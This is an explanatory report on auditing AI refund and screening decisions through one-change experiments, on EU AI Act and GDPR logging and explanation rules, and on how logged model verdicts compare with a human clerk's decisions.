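An auditor can test what caused a verdict without relying on the model's own explanation, by changing one thing in the message, running both versions many times and comparing the verdicts. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues automated this test in *Would this change your answer?* (2026). In one of their cases, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code that called `randomNum(10, 2)` and gave the wrong range of results in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 replies, so the misleading names had caused the error.

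For the refund program, suppose the message is "My mug is in two pieces. I am FURIOUS. Order 5512." and the results are as follows:

| Change to the message | "True" in 30 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| "I am FURIOUS" removed | 27 |
| "Order 5512" removed | 5 |

The angry sentence caused most of the refusals of this message, whatever reason the model gave. The third row tests a harmless edit for comparison, because an edit can change the answer for reasons unrelated to its content. In Rastogi's strongest finding, an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when he added it to the profile the model had criticised than when he added it to one it hadn't mentioned. Chance also matters, since with 30 runs per version, two rates near 50% can differ by 25 percentage points through chance alone.

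A clear result applies only to this message and this model version. Showing that the model penalises angry customers in general would require making the same edit to a few hundred messages. The result also doesn't reveal the computation inside the model, a limit that Karvonen and colleagues stress about their own explanations. They tried three tools that read a model's internal numbers, and none helped another model predict which edits would change the behaviour, so for now running the experiment is more informative than inspecting the model's internals.

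Changing one fact at a time can also miss a cause. If a customer writes "It arrived in two pieces, and I've kept the shards", removing either half leaves a message that reports a broken item. The answer stays "true" both times, so a tester could wrongly conclude that neither half mattered. Testers can avoid this mistake by also removing both halves together, but the number of combinations doubles with each additional fact.

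Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a full investigation at 1 to 2 dollars, most of it for using a strong model to generate the edits. If a person chooses five edits instead, 150 runs at a tenth of a cent each cost 15 cents.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act places its logging duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI for the uses listed in its Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in certain regulated products under Annex I. A shop's refund condition would almost certainly fall outside both. A condition such as "the applicant has managed a team", in software that screens job applications, could well fall inside. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed several of the dates:

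| Rule | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk systems can log events automatically throughout their life | December 2, 2027 (Annex III); August 2, 2028 (Annex I) |
| AI Act, Article 26(6) | Organisations that use such a system keep its logs for at least six months | The same dates |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A person whom a decision seriously affects can obtain an explanation | August 2, 2026, by its wording |
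| GDPR, Article 22 | Limits on decisions that software makes alone | May 25, 2018 |

In activeMind.legal's copy of Article 26(6), the duty covers only logs under the organisation's control, and other EU or national law, "in particular" data-protection law, can override the six-month minimum. The Act therefore allows for conflict between logging and privacy but leaves each organisation to resolve it. Systems in service before the new dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The wording doesn't settle whether a forced move to a new model version counts as such a change.

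Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, the person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers most Annex III uses, even if a human made the final decision based on the system's output. The amended list of dates in Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not postpone Article 86, so the general date of August 2, 2026 applies. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. It is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

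The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, is older and doesn't depend on a list of high-risk uses. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions exist for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent, but under contract or consent the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. The refund program sends every doubtful claim to a clerk, so its refusals are not solely automated, provided the clerk really makes the decision.

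The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified what such an explanation must contain in a ruling on February 27, 2025, which its *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrets must show the material to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

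The case didn't involve a language model, but the experiment with one changed fact comes closest to what the court suggests. Sending a customer the prompt would reveal the rule but not how the message led to the verdict, and a reason that the model wrote after its verdict may not describe what it "actually applied". Since the model may no longer be available by the time someone asks, a company that makes serious decisions this way would be wise to run the experiment whenever it refuses someone and store the result.

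### When a logged verdict is easier to review than a clerk's

Human judgement is often no easier to explain than a model's. A clerk who refuses a claim may write nothing down, and may not know the real reason. In a 1970s experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People tended to pick the pair on the far right, but they explained their choice by its quality, and nobody mentioned its position.

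A logged verdict has advantages over an unrecorded human one. An auditor can look up 200 similar messages to see how the program treated them, or change one word in a message and ask the model again 30 times. The auditor couldn't run that second test on a clerk, who would remember the first conversation. In the humanities case, the judge could quote ChatGPT's written replies, whether or not they accurately explained how it reached its answers.

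The advantage depends on how people use the record, because a reviewer who reads the model's reason first can be misled by it. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 14 models judged whether answers were correct, with and without a plausible explanation attached. The explanation lowered their rejection rate by about 11 percentage points for right answers and by a similar amount for wrong ones, so they became more lenient but no better at telling the two apart. Two of the 14, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, hardly changed. People may react differently from models, but a shop can easily avoid the risk by having the clerk read the message and record a decision before seeing the model's verdict.

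The log also has to record what people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs and model versions is not enough when people and AI decide together, because many failures come from unclear roles and poor oversight. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, asks for a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, and the events that trigger a review. With those entries, the shop can check whether its clerks are really reviewing the verdicts. If a condition has a 4% error rate and a clerk has approved all of the last 400 verdicts, the clerk has probably approved about 16 wrong ones.
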